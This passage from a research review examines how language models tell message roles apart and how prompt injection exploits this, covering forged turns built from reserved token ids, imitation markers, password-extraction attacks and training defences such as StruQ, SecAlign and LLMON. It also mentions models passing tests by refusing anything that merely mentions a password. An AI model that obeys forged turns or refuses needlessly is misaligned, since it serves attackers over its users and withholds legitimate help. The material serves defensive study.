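The probe learns only from markers, but that does not prevent it from responding to other things. Suppose that reasoning markers shift a token's activations by $m$ and reasoning style shifts them by $s$. The log odds that the probe gives to reasoning over user text then change by

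$$(w_{\text{reasoning}} - w_{\text{user}}) \cdot m \qquad \text{and} \qquad (w_{\text{reasoning}} - w_{\text{user}}) \cdot s$$

Training makes the first number large but does nothing to bring the second to zero, because ordinary web text contains hardly any passages in the style of a model's reasoning. The high scores for unmarked text therefore show that the two shifts overlap in the direction the probe measures. That alone does not establish the paper's stronger claim that the model has one feature for both, and a footnote limits the claim to "overlapping linear projections".

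A model also may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B's activations to predict whether it would follow the system or the user when the two conflicted, with a balanced accuracy of 97%. A classifier given only a description of each test case reached 80%. But when they shifted the activations along the direction that best separated the two outcomes, compliance with the system rose only from 13.2% to 15.6%. Shifting them along a different direction raised it to 53.0%. The experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* change the text but not the activations, so they don't test whether the model acts on the directions that the paper's probe reads.

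The probes also read only content tokens, although attention lets the model retrieve information from the markers when needed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* that when Qwen3.8-27B and the gpt-oss models identify who wrote a message, they draw on role information mainly at the tokens that close the message. A probe that skips those tokens could miss much of what the markers contribute.

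The four models in the main test are also medium-sized, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b is unusually well suited to linear probes, which work only if the activations for different roles lie in different directions. Ye and colleagues write that user and assistant text separated well in every model they tried, that reasoning text did so less often, and that gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles especially well. Edelman and colleagues call such probes inconsistent, and got a much more reliable detector by training on whole artificial conversations.

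### Neutral text

The probes' success is evidence that markers have some effect, because the probes could not have learned to tell the roles apart if markers left no trace on neutral text.

Li and colleagues studied this case in 25 open models. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions, with no instructions and no "I" or "you", and placed each one in an assistant, user or system message. In 13 of the models, including gpt-oss-20b, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of the 13 could also say which messages were their own, and gpt-oss-20b did so at a rate of 77%.

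Unlike the probe studies, this one changed the activations. The researchers fitted a few directions in each layer along which the assistant and user versions differed most. They then replaced the assistant version's values in those directions with the user version's and left everything else unchanged. In all six models they edited, the rate at which the model claimed the message as its own fell to 7% or less. In several of the models, similar edits also changed which part the model played in a guessing game, although the game included no questions about who had written what. So markers can affect behaviour as well as activations when the style of the text doesn't indicate its source. In the user-message experiment, by contrast, the style strongly suggested a source that conflicted with the markers.

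Even on neutral text, a role marker's effect may come from tokens other than the role's name. When Qwen3.8-27B runs without reasoning, its template puts an empty reasoning block before each assistant message. With this block, the version of the text marked as assistant was distinct from the other versions at all 64 layers. Removing the block reduced this to nine layers and lowered the probability that the model would identify the message as its own from 79% to 10%.

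## Which matters more, the marker or the style of the text

Zhan and colleagues attribute most of a forged turn's authority to its reserved ids in three of four model families, while *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* concludes that style overrides markers. These conclusions can both be true because each study held fixed what the other varied. Zhan and colleagues changed how the boundary around the injected instruction was encoded but kept the instruction's wording the same, so their results are not evidence about style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* changed whole markers but never their encoding, so it can't isolate the effect of the reserved ids.

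The studies also measure different things, tool calls in one and activations in the other, and the two may not match. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injected instruction and a probe had detected the instruction. In 47% of those turns, the model wrote that the instruction was risky but then took no defensive action.

Both conclusions could therefore be right if a reserved marker opens a new turn and the style of the text determines whose turn it seems to be.

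### Few models in common

Only the Qwen3 family appears in both the encoding experiments and the main probe tests. In both, the text matters more than the marker, at least when Qwen3-8B reasons before acting. The large effects of reserved ids come from Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, which the probe study doesn't cover. Its other models are Nemotron-3-Nano and two versions of gpt-oss, and Zhan and colleagues report no encoding results for any of them. Differences between models may explain some of the disagreement.

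Even on Qwen3, the studies agree less than they appear to, because "text" refers to the style of a whole message in the probe study and to the characters of the marker itself in Zhan and colleagues' work. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised one letter in each split marker, the forged turn's success rate fell by 39.1 percentage points on Qwen3-8B. That model was evidently recognising a particular string, which is different from recognising that a passage sounds like a user. The same change lowered the success rate by 9.8 points on Qwen3-32B and changed it by less than five points on the other three models.

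Results from the GLM family hint that the marker and the style can both have large effects in closely related models. GLM-4.5 had one of the largest identity gaps. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports that GLM-4.5's successor, GLM-4.6, complied with 92% of harmful requests when they came with text in the style of a model's reasoning. But that figure alone doesn't separate the effect of the style from the effect of the argument in the text.

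### The same wrong claim under different roles

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (June 2026) measures how a model responds to the same text in different roles. The researchers inserted a wrong intermediate claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written reasoning. They kept only problems where the model carried on without correcting the claim, then asked it to audit its reasoning. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the reasoning. In the other versions, an exact copy also appeared in a user message, a tool result or a system message that labelled it as a memory.

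Another model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The study covers nine models and 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Baseline (%) | User message (points) | Tool result (points) | System memory (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | +60.0 | +3.3 | +86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0 | +93.3 | +26.7 | +76.7 |
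| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | +26.7 | +26.7 | +53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | +40.0 | +36.7 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, arithmetic | 53.3 | −3.3 | 0.0 | +30.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 76.7 | +16.7 | +3.3 | +16.7 |

At least one external role significantly raised the rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, or 9 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Llama-3.3-70B clearly treats a line of arithmetic differently in a user message than in its own reasoning, which it should not do if style alone determined the role.

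The results for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, the models in the table most like those in the probe study, are closer to what the style explanation predicts. Putting the claim in a user message or tool result made no significant difference for either model. gpt-oss-20b had little room to improve, but Qwen3-30B had plenty, as the memory version shows.

The memory version's large effect is weaker evidence about roles than it appears. When a nonsense word replaced the memory label, Qwen2.5-72B's rate was 30.0%, no higher than the 33% to 40% for brackets and other wrappers with no role, so the system role by itself had no measurable effect.

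Repeating the claim is another possible cause, because the baseline contains it only once. The researchers checked this on Qwen2.5-72B by placing the second copy inside the model's reasoning, which gave a rate of 23.3%. A user message containing only the claim gave 43.3%. The difference of 20 points, or six problems out of 30, is the cleanest estimate of the role's own effect on that model.

The role had more effect on whether the model pointed out the error than on whether it solved the problem. When the claim came from a tool, Llama-3.3-70B flagged it only 3.3% of the time but gave the right final answer 86.7% of the time. None of the changes in final accuracy on the two largest open models was statistically significant.

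In a separate test on problems it had originally solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim 83.3% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from an external role. When the claim came from a system memory, adding one plain sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true without checking it raised the rate from 3.3% to 70%, so ordinary wording can override much of even a strong role effect.

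The study has no successful internal measurement to accompany these results. A linear classifier using the final layer's embeddings was no better at predicting whether Qwen2.5-72B would flag the error than always guessing the more common outcome.

### Moving instructions between the system and the user

Two earlier studies report mixed results from moving instructions between roles, although *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* cites them for the finding that this often leaves the output unchanged.

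Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models two incompatible formatting rules, one from the system and one from the user. On average, the models followed the system's rule and not the user's in 9.6% to 45.8% of replies, although they followed a rule given alone in at least 75%. System messages therefore don't reliably take priority, but the role may still have an effect, because a model that always favoured the user would also score close to zero.

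Geng and colleagues ran a better test of the role when they added a sentence saying which rule had priority. Moving that sentence from the system message to the user message changed obedience by less than five points in five of the models and raised it by about 10 points in GPT-4o. Labelling the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" raised it by 17 to 43 points. In these models, plain labels in the text had more effect than the location of the priority sentence.

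*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared compatible instructions spread across several roles with the same instructions merged into one user message. GPT-4o's average score was 91.0 with separate roles and 91.9 with the merged message, and Qwen-2-72B's was 85.7 against 87.6. LLaMA-3.1-70B's average fell much further, from 92.3 with the merged message to 78.8 with separate roles. Claude 3 Sonnet's average fell by only 0.8 points, but its scores on individual tasks changed by an average of 7.2 points, some up and some down.

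These models date from 2024, but newer ones also vary. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) put the same block of rules either in the system message or at the start of the user message. With 160 rules, putting them in the user message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash. It made no clear difference for Sonnet 5.

Averages across models can hide this completely. In tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, giving an instruction its own system message had effects ranging from +45 points in Gemma-4-31B to −29 in Llama-3.1-8B, but the average across the eight models was only about +2. Gemma-3-27B is a useful check because its template has no separate system role and puts the system's text inside the user's turn. The effect in that model was +2.

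They also varied how forcefully each instruction was worded. In gpt-oss-20b, wording that claimed authority raised compliance with the system by 27 points, while the system role itself raised it by 20. The same wording had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. A role and a textual cue therefore had similar effects in one model, although claiming authority isn't the same as writing in a role's usual style.

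### An extra boundary between two questions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Separator Injection Attack*, altered the role markers in four older open models. Swapping the user and assistant markers around a question lowered accuracy, and Llama-3's best and worst results on multiple-choice questions differed by 24.5 points. The marker after the question mattered more than the one before it, which is unsurprising because it determines whose text the model is supposed to write next.

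Their other experiment is more informative. They put two questions in one user message, then added a second user marker between them. Conversations normally alternate between speakers, so a user marker straight after a user's question, with no reply between them, is outside its usual place. The researchers measured the preference for the first question as

$$B = P(\text{answers the first}) - P(\text{answers the second})$$

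and averaged it over both orders of the questions. Without the extra marker, the average was 0.25, a mild preference for the first question. With it, the average was −0.91, so the models answered almost nothing but the second.

Both questions belonged to the user and their wording hadn't changed, so the marker had its effect without changing anyone's role. This supports the idea that it works mainly as a boundary. Training can apparently make ordinary words an effective boundary too, so the marker doesn't have to be a reserved id. Vicuna, whose template writes its role markers in ordinary text, went from 0.30 to −0.995 when both questions were classification tasks.

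### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies varies the encoding of a marker, the style of the text and its position in the same models while recording both actions and probe readings. An experiment could do this with harmless instructions, such as Balp-Straffon and colleagues' pairs of incompatible output rules, which a program can check. The user would ask for one format, and a tool result would contain a forged user boundary followed by a rule requiring the other.

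The researchers would encode that boundary as reserved ids or as subwords, keeping the total number of tokens equal. They would word the rule either as a user's request or in the style of tool data, and place it early in the sequence or several thousand tokens later. They would first have to check that the model follows both wordings equally well in a genuine user message, because a difference in clarity could otherwise look like an effect of style.

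For each prompt, they would record whether the model followed the rule and how strongly a role probe assigned the rule's words to the user or the system. In their strong forms, the two explanations predict these levels for both measurements:

| Boundary | Style of the rule | Position | If the marker decides | If style and position decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reserved ids | user request | early | high | high |
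| reserved ids | user request | late | high | high |
| reserved ids | tool data | early | high | medium |
| reserved ids | tool data | late | high | low |
| subwords | user request | early | low | high |
| subwords | user request | late | low | high |
| subwords | tool data | early | low | medium |
| subwords | tool data | late | low | low |

The "medium" entries reflect the probe study's finding that early text looks more like system text. The most useful comparison is between a late rule that is written like tool data and follows reserved ids, and a late rule that is written like a user's message and follows subwords. The marker and style explanations predict opposite results for these two cases.

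A model could also respond to both cues. To measure this, let $p$ be the probability that the model follows the rule, and fit

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_M M + \beta_S S + \beta_P P + \beta_{MS} M S$$

separately for each model. Here $M$ is 1 for reserved ids, $S$ is 1 for a user's style and $P$ is 1 for an early position. The marker explanation predicts a large $\beta_M$ and almost nothing for the other effects, while the style explanation predicts large values of $\beta_S$ and $\beta_P$. If style matters more once a real boundary has opened a new turn, $\beta_{MS}$ will be positive. Log odds also make the results easier to compare when some success rates are near 100%.

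If reserved ids raise both obedience and the probe's score, the marker is changing the role that the model assigns to the text. If they raise obedience but not the score, the marker is probably acting as a boundary, as in the experiment with two questions. For a fair comparison, the probe's training data would have to include conversations with several roles, in which markers appear mid-sequence.

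The models should include Llama-3.1-8B, Seed-OSS-36B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, which cover both sides of the disagreement. Those that can reason before acting should run with reasoning both on and off, because this setting greatly changed Qwen3-8B's results. With 400 prompts in each of the eight cells, each model would need 3,200 runs per setting. At success rates near 50%, the standard error for a difference between two cells would be about 3.5 percentage points, so the experiment could detect effects much smaller than most of those in dispute.

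## Whether training can teach a model where role tokens belong

A role token should change the model's behaviour only where the template uses it to mark a boundary. Anywhere else, such as in a web page or a pasted line of code, the model should treat it as quoted text that it can copy, discuss or ignore. Ordinary training does not teach the model to treat misplaced tokens this way. Zhan and colleagues found that instruction tuning strengthens a model's response to reserved markers even when the markers are in the wrong place.

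Training can teach a model to tell genuine role markers from forged ones only if the two differ in its input. Imitation markers made of subwords differ from genuine ones, and a single reserved id in the middle of a sentence is also distinguishable. But a complete forged turn encoded with reserved ids can be identical to a genuine one. Edelman and colleagues point out that this happens in their artificial data, where replacing the imitation markers in the fullest forgery with real ones produces two ordinary messages.

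Suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of the training examples with a certain sequence $x$ are forgeries. The model that fits the data best then gives a reply $y$ the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = (1-\rho)\, p_{\text{genuine}}(y \mid x) + \rho\, p_{\text{quoted}}(y \mid x)$$

where the two terms on the right describe correct replies to a genuine turn and to quoted text. If 5% are forgeries, the model will ignore 5% of genuine turns and obey 95% of forged ones. More training on the same sequences can't improve on this.

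### Harmless training data and hostile tests

Even in the solvable cases, a model can score well without learning roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that studies of prompt injection usually put malicious instructions only in user messages, in both training and testing. A model that has only learned to recognise malicious wording will therefore do well.

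GPT-3.5 appeared to lose nearly all of its sensitivity to who had lifted a restriction after it was fine-tuned to rank system instructions above user ones. In the experiment, the system message said when to refuse, and the researchers lifted those limits with a sentence in either the user's message or the system message. The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time.

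For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues therefore trained on harmless examples and tested on attacks. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 conversations in which the user's message could be read either as data for the system's task or as a separate request. In one, the system's task is to predict whether the answer to a question will be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?", so the correct reply is "Hypothetical".

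In the tests, the system message set up a password check and the user's message tried to get around it. The attacks came from two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust. The table gives the share of correct replies:

| Test | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | With swapped examples added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10 | 90 | 94 |
| Gandalf, ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 |
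| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4 | 33 | 96 |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4 | 33 | 72 |

The model had learned which kinds of task count as instructions, whatever their role, so the scores in the middle column don't show progress on roles. In one failure, the system's task was to look for a password, but the model did a grammar check the user had asked for, which was similar to the system tasks in the training data. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples, the replies hardly changed.

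The fix was to add training examples with the two contents swapped, so the type of task no longer gave away the role. This raised the extraction test score from 33% to 96%.

### The beginning-of-text shortcut

The repaired model also did worse when general remarks came before the task, as they often do in real system messages. Wang and colleagues added such remarks, starting with "You are an AI assistant", to a test in which the user tried to make the model begin its reply with a particular word. Its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% after they added the first few. On the Gandalf summarization test, the same kind of remarks did much less harm after the key instruction than before it.

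The remarks are themselves instructions, so their meaning could have caused the failure. To test distance alone, the researchers first replaced the remarks with blank filler. They then kept the text unchanged and altered only the position ids, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. These normally count up from zero, but software can set them to anything. In both tests, the farther the key instruction was from the beginning, the less the model treated it as an instruction, even though it was still inside the system message.

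This fits the experiment in which gpt-oss-20b's own system prompt hardly registered as system text at token 100. The cause is probably the same, since the system message always came first in Wang and colleagues' data. Adding training examples with neutral remarks before the key instruction reduces the problem. The researchers object that there is no end to such fixes, because a model can always learn another shortcut.

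### A gap in the position ids

Their alternative, position-enhanced fine-tuning, makes the difference between roles larger in the input. If the last system token has position $k$, the software adds a constant $d$ to every later position:

$$p'_t = \begin{cases} t & t \le k \\ t + d & t > k \end{cases}$$

Here is their example with a gap of 512:

| Text | Usual position ids | Position ids with the gap |
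|---|---|---|
| token that begins the text | 0 | 0 |
| system header (three tokens) | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| "Extract verbs from input" | 4–7 | 4–7 |
| token that ends the system's turn | 8 | 8 |
| user header (three tokens) | 9–11 | 521–523 |
| "Translate" | 12 | 524 |

The order within each message stays the same. The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version that also trained the input vectors of the delimiters, mainly the two tokens that enclose the role name. All three used the original data, without swapped examples:

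| Model and test | Ordinary (%) | Delimiter vectors trained (%) | Position gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gandalf summarization | 90 | 93 | 85 |
| Llama, Gandalf ignore | 86 | 89 | 94 |
| Llama, Tensor Trust extraction | 33 | 35 | 62 |
| Llama, Tensor Trust hijacking | 33 | 32 | 37 |
| Gemma, Tensor Trust extraction | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| Gemma, Tensor Trust hijacking | 37 | 37 | 50 |

On both Gandalf tests, Gemma scored 99% or 100% with every method.

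The gap helped most on extraction, but training on swapped examples with ordinary position ids did better there (96%) and on hijacking (72%). Better data therefore helped more than the gap on these tests. The gap helped more clearly against the beginning-of-text shortcut. Among models trained with the swapped examples, those with a gap did best when general remarks came before the key instruction. Accuracy on ordinary password checks was only slightly lower, at 96% to 97% for Llama, compared with 98% after ordinary fine-tuning.

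Wang and colleagues argue that training the delimiters helped little because a delimiter marks only one point, while shifting positions marks every token of the message. They also suspect that pretraining gives models strong mechanisms for picking out the first tokens, such as the attention sink, but little practice with delimiters.

The training setup probably contributed to this result. The same two tokens enclose both the word "system" and the word "user", so better vectors for those tokens can make a boundary clearer but can't indicate whose turn is starting. The system message also always came first, so a model could get every training example right from the order of the messages alone. Once it could, the loss would do little to train it to use the delimiters.

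The software could set the gap from its list of messages, so that a forged marker inside a message would not get one. That might help against forged turns, but Wang and colleagues did not test it. The method also changes the model's input, much as segment embeddings and ASIDE do, so its success isn't purely a result of training.

### Training models to ignore instructions in data

Other projects train directly on injected instructions and report much better scores. *StruQ* (2024) uses reserved tokens to separate instructions, data and responses, and filters those tokens out of any outside text. It trains a base model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples where the data contains an instruction that the correct reply ignores. Some injected instructions also imitate the layout of a finished exchange.

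Each delimiter had several parts, which could be either reserved tokens or ordinary text. The developers tested whether every part needed to be reserved. Security was best when all of them were reserved, with no loss of usefulness.

*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that known hand-written attacks on a model trained with StruQ succeed close to 0% of the time. Attacks found by automatic optimisation, in which a program searches for the model's weaknesses, succeed in about 60% of cases.

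*SecAlign* (2024) trains on pairs of replies to the same input. In one example, the task is to write a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and the data contains an injected question, "Do dinosaurs exist?" Training raises the probability of the reply that writes the function relative to the one that discusses dinosaurs. About 90% of the injections are plain instructions like this one. The other 10% include imitation delimiters, drawn from hundreds of variants so that the model doesn't memorise a few. *May I have your Attention?* counts SecAlign among the defences that rely on fine-tuning, and presents attacks that break such defences by exploiting the model's architecture.

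Neither method teaches a model what to do with a real delimiter in the wrong place. StruQ's filter is meant to keep the model from ever receiving one. Training on badly formed conversations can also lower a model's general performance. *ChatBug* (2024) reports that adversarial training had this effect, though it made the model much harder to manipulate with inputs that departed from its chat template.

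### Training on the instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy is a rule for conflicts between roles. OpenAI's version ranks system messages first, then developer, user and tool messages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it as a process of elimination. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the set of replies still allowed after the higher-ranking roles, and let $C_i$ be the set that satisfies the next role's instructions. Then

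$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A lower-ranking instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher one.

Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on this rule with reinforcement learning. Each task has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as to include the word "kiwi", and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. Another model fills the slot by proposing a message, testing it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revising it. A short program then checks whether the reply obeys the high-ranking instruction. The tasks are easy so that failures come from the conflict between instructions rather than from difficulty.

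Training raised the model's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model also became more robust to attacks it had not trained on, including a set that inserts a fake system message. In a harder test, 127 paid testers could refine their attacks as they went. They succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). However, an attacking model trained against the finished version got steadily better at breaking it.

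Here too, a model can use a shortcut, passing many such tests by refusing whenever a word like "password" appears, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that only look forbidden. Without these, robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score on tests for needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Everyday conflicts between instructions can also serve as training data. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses cases such as a system message that requires JSON and a user who wants plain text. A logic program determines which instructions apply, and training favours replies that follow them.

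Both methods teach a model to prioritise instructions by role once it has identified the roles. A model could apply the ranking perfectly and still be wrong about where a message begins. The fake system messages are more relevant to that problem, but a model can also resist them by recognising a suspicious claim of authority, without working out where the message begins.

### Execution by reference in LLMON

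IBM's LLMON separates a marker's presence from its authority. Hind, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *LLMON*, describe a notation with six reserved tokens that enclose and name blocks of text. An instruction takes effect only if a separate execution block refers to it by name. One of their examples works like this:

| Block | Content |
|---|---|
| instruction f | Translate the text into French |
| instruction g | Count the number of words in the given sentence |
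| instruction h | Summarize the text in one short sentence |
| data 1 | The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog |
| execution y | run instruction g on data 1 |

The correct answer is 9. All three instructions have genuine markers, so the model can't pick one by looking for a marker, and it can't rely on position if the order varies.

Hind and colleagues trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters on up to 2.9 billion tokens in this notation, including examples with unused instructions. On 100 test prompts with several instructions, the models scored 83% to 88%, which shows that models can learn the notation. The same base models trained on ordinary chat templates scored at most 0.4%. But they had never learned what an execution block means, so the comparison doesn't show that chat templates are incapable of separating instructions.

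Granite-4.0-Micro's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.5% to 43.4% after training with LLMON and to 40.0% after training with chat templates, so the LLMON notation was not the main cause of the drop.

The follow-up, *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026), trained two newer Granite models on 4.6 billion tokens. It added 130,000 examples in which the correct reply ignores injected instructions that no execution block refers to. The models then went through reinforcement learning, followed by training on about 1,000 pairs of their own replies to injected instructions in tool results.

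| Test, success rate of attacks | 3B, chat template (%) | 3B, LLMON (%) | 8B, chat template (%) | 8B, LLMON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| instructions hidden in task data | 100.0 | 0.1 | 96.3 | 0.02 |
| instructions hidden in tool results | 99.2 | 5.6 | 52.8 | 3.1 |
| IBM's own indirect attacks | 97.2 | 15.4 | 99.3 | 20.2 |

The last row comes from a separate exercise by IBM's security team, which reports the result as the share of attacks that fail. In the part of the exercise that differed from the training data, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time against the smaller model and 24.1% against the larger one. This is still a large improvement, but the near-zero rates in the first row don't carry over to every new attack. The average score across six abilities did not change for the smaller model and fell by 1.4 points for the larger one, mostly because of a drop in mathematics.

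Shbita and colleagues also measured what share of the smaller model's attention to instructions went to the selected instruction. At layer 28, the share was 87% for the LLMON model and 38% for the chat model. In the example they examined closely, the two models hardly differed in the first twenty layers. The researchers note that attention weights alone do not establish the cause.

LLMON comes close to teaching a model that a reserved marker can be present without having any effect. However, the software writes the unused instructions in properly formed blocks, so the markers are still in their trained positions. The execution block now determines which instructions the model follows. If a server encoded LLMON's markers in external text as reserved ids, that text could contain its own execution block, and the original problem would return. To prevent this, Shbita and colleagues rely on the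 tokenizer, not training, to keep ordinary text from producing the reserved tokens.

### Training against imitation markers

Edelman and colleagues directly trained models to ignore markers, using imitations made of ordinary tokens. Their work also helps explain why other training tends not to address this problem.

In one experiment, researchers instruction-tuned a small artificial model, which then identified speakers by the content of their messages. They next put a message containing tokens typical of another role in half of the training conversations, and kept the reply that was correct for the message's true role. The model learned to use structure instead of content, and messages in another role's style no longer fooled it. But imitation role markers now fooled it, although it had resisted them before.

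Their mathematical model gives the reason. In one setting, its second layer looks for the latest role name that follows an opening marker, by giving each position $j$ a score:

$$S_j = \kappa j + \beta\,(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}})$$

The first term favours recent positions, and $n_j$ is 1 if the token is "user" or "tool". The other two quantities are close to 1 if the previous token is a real or an imitation opening marker, respectively. The number $\eta$ sets how much weight the model gives imitations, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as real markers). If the training data contains no imitations, $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is always zero and $\eta$ has no effect on the loss, so training can't teach the model to set $\eta$ to 0 rather than 1.

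The small model learned during pretraining to treat imitation role tokens like real ones, because a tenth of its pretraining conversations used only ordinary tokens as separators. Web text that shows conversations with written-out role markers could have a similar effect on large models.

The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B to say whether a quoted passage came from a tool. One copy trained on tool results with misleading content, and the other on tool results with imitation markers in four formats. The tests used new formats and new kinds of task:

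| Test | Before (%) | Trained on misleading content (%) | Trained on imitation markers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary conversations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| new misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| six other new imitations | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

This is the best evidence that training can teach a model which markers count. The second copy rejected every imitation of Qwen's own format, although it had never trained on any. The result is compatible with Wang and colleagues getting little benefit from delimiters, because the order of the messages in their data already gave the answer, while this training required the copy to distinguish reserved ids from imitations.

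However, the training did not transfer at all to misleading content. The models also only answered questions about who had written a passage, which is easier to grade than behaviour in a long task. Current models do badly when they have to act. In Edelman and colleagues' tool-use tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 always carried out the request in a forged user turn, even though the turn's markers were ordinary text.

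### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model on reserved control tokens deliberately misplaced inside content. StruQ keeps these tokens out of content, LLMON puts them in proper blocks, and Edelman and colleagues use imitations of them. A misplaced real token might be harder to ignore than an imitation for a model that already distinguishes the two.

To test whether training can teach a model where role tokens belong, an experiment could insert single reserved token ids into the tool results, pasted code and user messages of harmless conversations. The conversations should be harmless because, if stray tokens always appeared next to suspicious requests, the model could learn to detect the requests instead. Each conversation would be paired with one in which the same token opens a genuine turn. Length, position, style and type of task would have to vary in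 the same way in both sets, or the model could use one of them to tell the sets apart.

The loss could be the ordinary one, applied to both kinds of example:

$$L = -\log p(y_b \mid x_b) - \lambda \log p(y_c \mid x_c)$$

Here $x_b$ contains the marker at a real turn boundary, and $y_b$ answers the new turn. In $x_c$ the marker is inside content, and $y_c$ is a correct reply to the whole message. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the misplaced cases count. As in ordinary fine-tuning, only the words of the reply would count toward the loss, so the model would not be trained to produce stray markers.

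A second copy of the model would train on the same text, with the misplaced markers encoded as subwords. Comparing the two copies would separate the effect of the misplaced ids from the effect of extra training on unusual documents.

The tests should use placements that the training left out. If the model trained on opening markers in the middle of sentences, researchers could test it on closing markers, on markers at the start of a line, and on markers in longer documents or in kinds of message that had no stray markers in training. Success only on the trained placements would mean that the model had memorised exceptions. The model should still respond to unusual but genuine boundaries, such as two user messages in a row, because ignoring every unexpected marker would be a mistake similar to refusing harmless requests. The training data should exclude complete forged turns that are identical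 to genuine ones, since they would only teach the model to ignore some real users.

Finally, the model must still be able to discuss the tokens. Qwen's line of code that prints the end-of-document marker is a good test. If the line arrives as four ids, including the real marker (151643), and the user asks for an exact copy, the correct reply spells out the marker in ordinary subwords, as in the eight-id encoding. If the model generates 151643, the serving software may end the reply there. If the model has learned to skip the token, the copied code will be missing the marker.

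## Whether the model needs a role signal that outsiders cannot write

A person who pastes a chat log into a message can produce exactly the same input as the conversation in the log. In the fourteen-token Qwen3 example, the user writes "Hello assistant" and the model replies "Hello user". Suppose that a user instead sends a single message containing both lines and the markers between them, and that the server encodes those markers with their reserved ids. The template then adds its own markers around the message, and the result is the same fourteen ids:

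| Positions | Ids | Source in the real exchange | Source in the pasted message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 151644, 872, 198 | template | template |
| 4–5 | 9707, 17847 | user | user |
| 6–10 | 151645, 198, 151644, 77091, 198 | template | user |
| 11–12 | 9707, 1196 | model | user |
| 13–14 | 151645, 198 | template | template |

Let $R(c)$ be the sequence that the template and tokenizer produce from a conversation $c$. If two conversations $c_1$ and $c_2$ produce the same sequence, then for every reply $y$

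$$R(c_1) = R(c_2) \;\Rightarrow\; p(y \mid R(c_1)) = p(y \mid R(c_2))$$

This is true whatever the model's weights are, so no amount of training can make the model treat the two conversations differently.

The argument applies only to sequences that a genuine conversation could also produce. Training can still teach a model to reject placements that the template never creates, such as a stray marker in a line of code or a second system message in a format that allows only one.

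### Encoding content with ordinary tokens

The ambiguity disappears if the server never uses reserved ids for message content. Every 151644 in the sequence then comes from the template, and a program could recover the original list of messages by splitting the sequence at the markers.

Zhan and colleagues encode trusted and untrusted text separately, and for the untrusted part they remove the step that turns a marker's name into its id. That is enough for most models, but the open model Kimi-K2 has five tool markers in its ordinary vocabulary, where the usual merging of subwords could produce them. For such cases, the encoder looks for the shortest sequence of tokens that spells the text without using a reserved id. Such a sequence always exists because the vocabulary includes all 256 single bytes.

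Yang and colleagues do much the same by giving control tokens ids but no names that the content encoder could match. Their method gives the same ids as the standard tokenizer on ordinary prompts, so it doesn't reduce performance there. It also helps models handle harmless text about markers. Average accuracy rose from 8.5% to 59.9% on a test that asked models to copy, identify, count or redact markers in a message.

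The method can't protect a template like DeepSeek-7B-Chat's, whose role markers are ordinary text that a message can imitate exactly.

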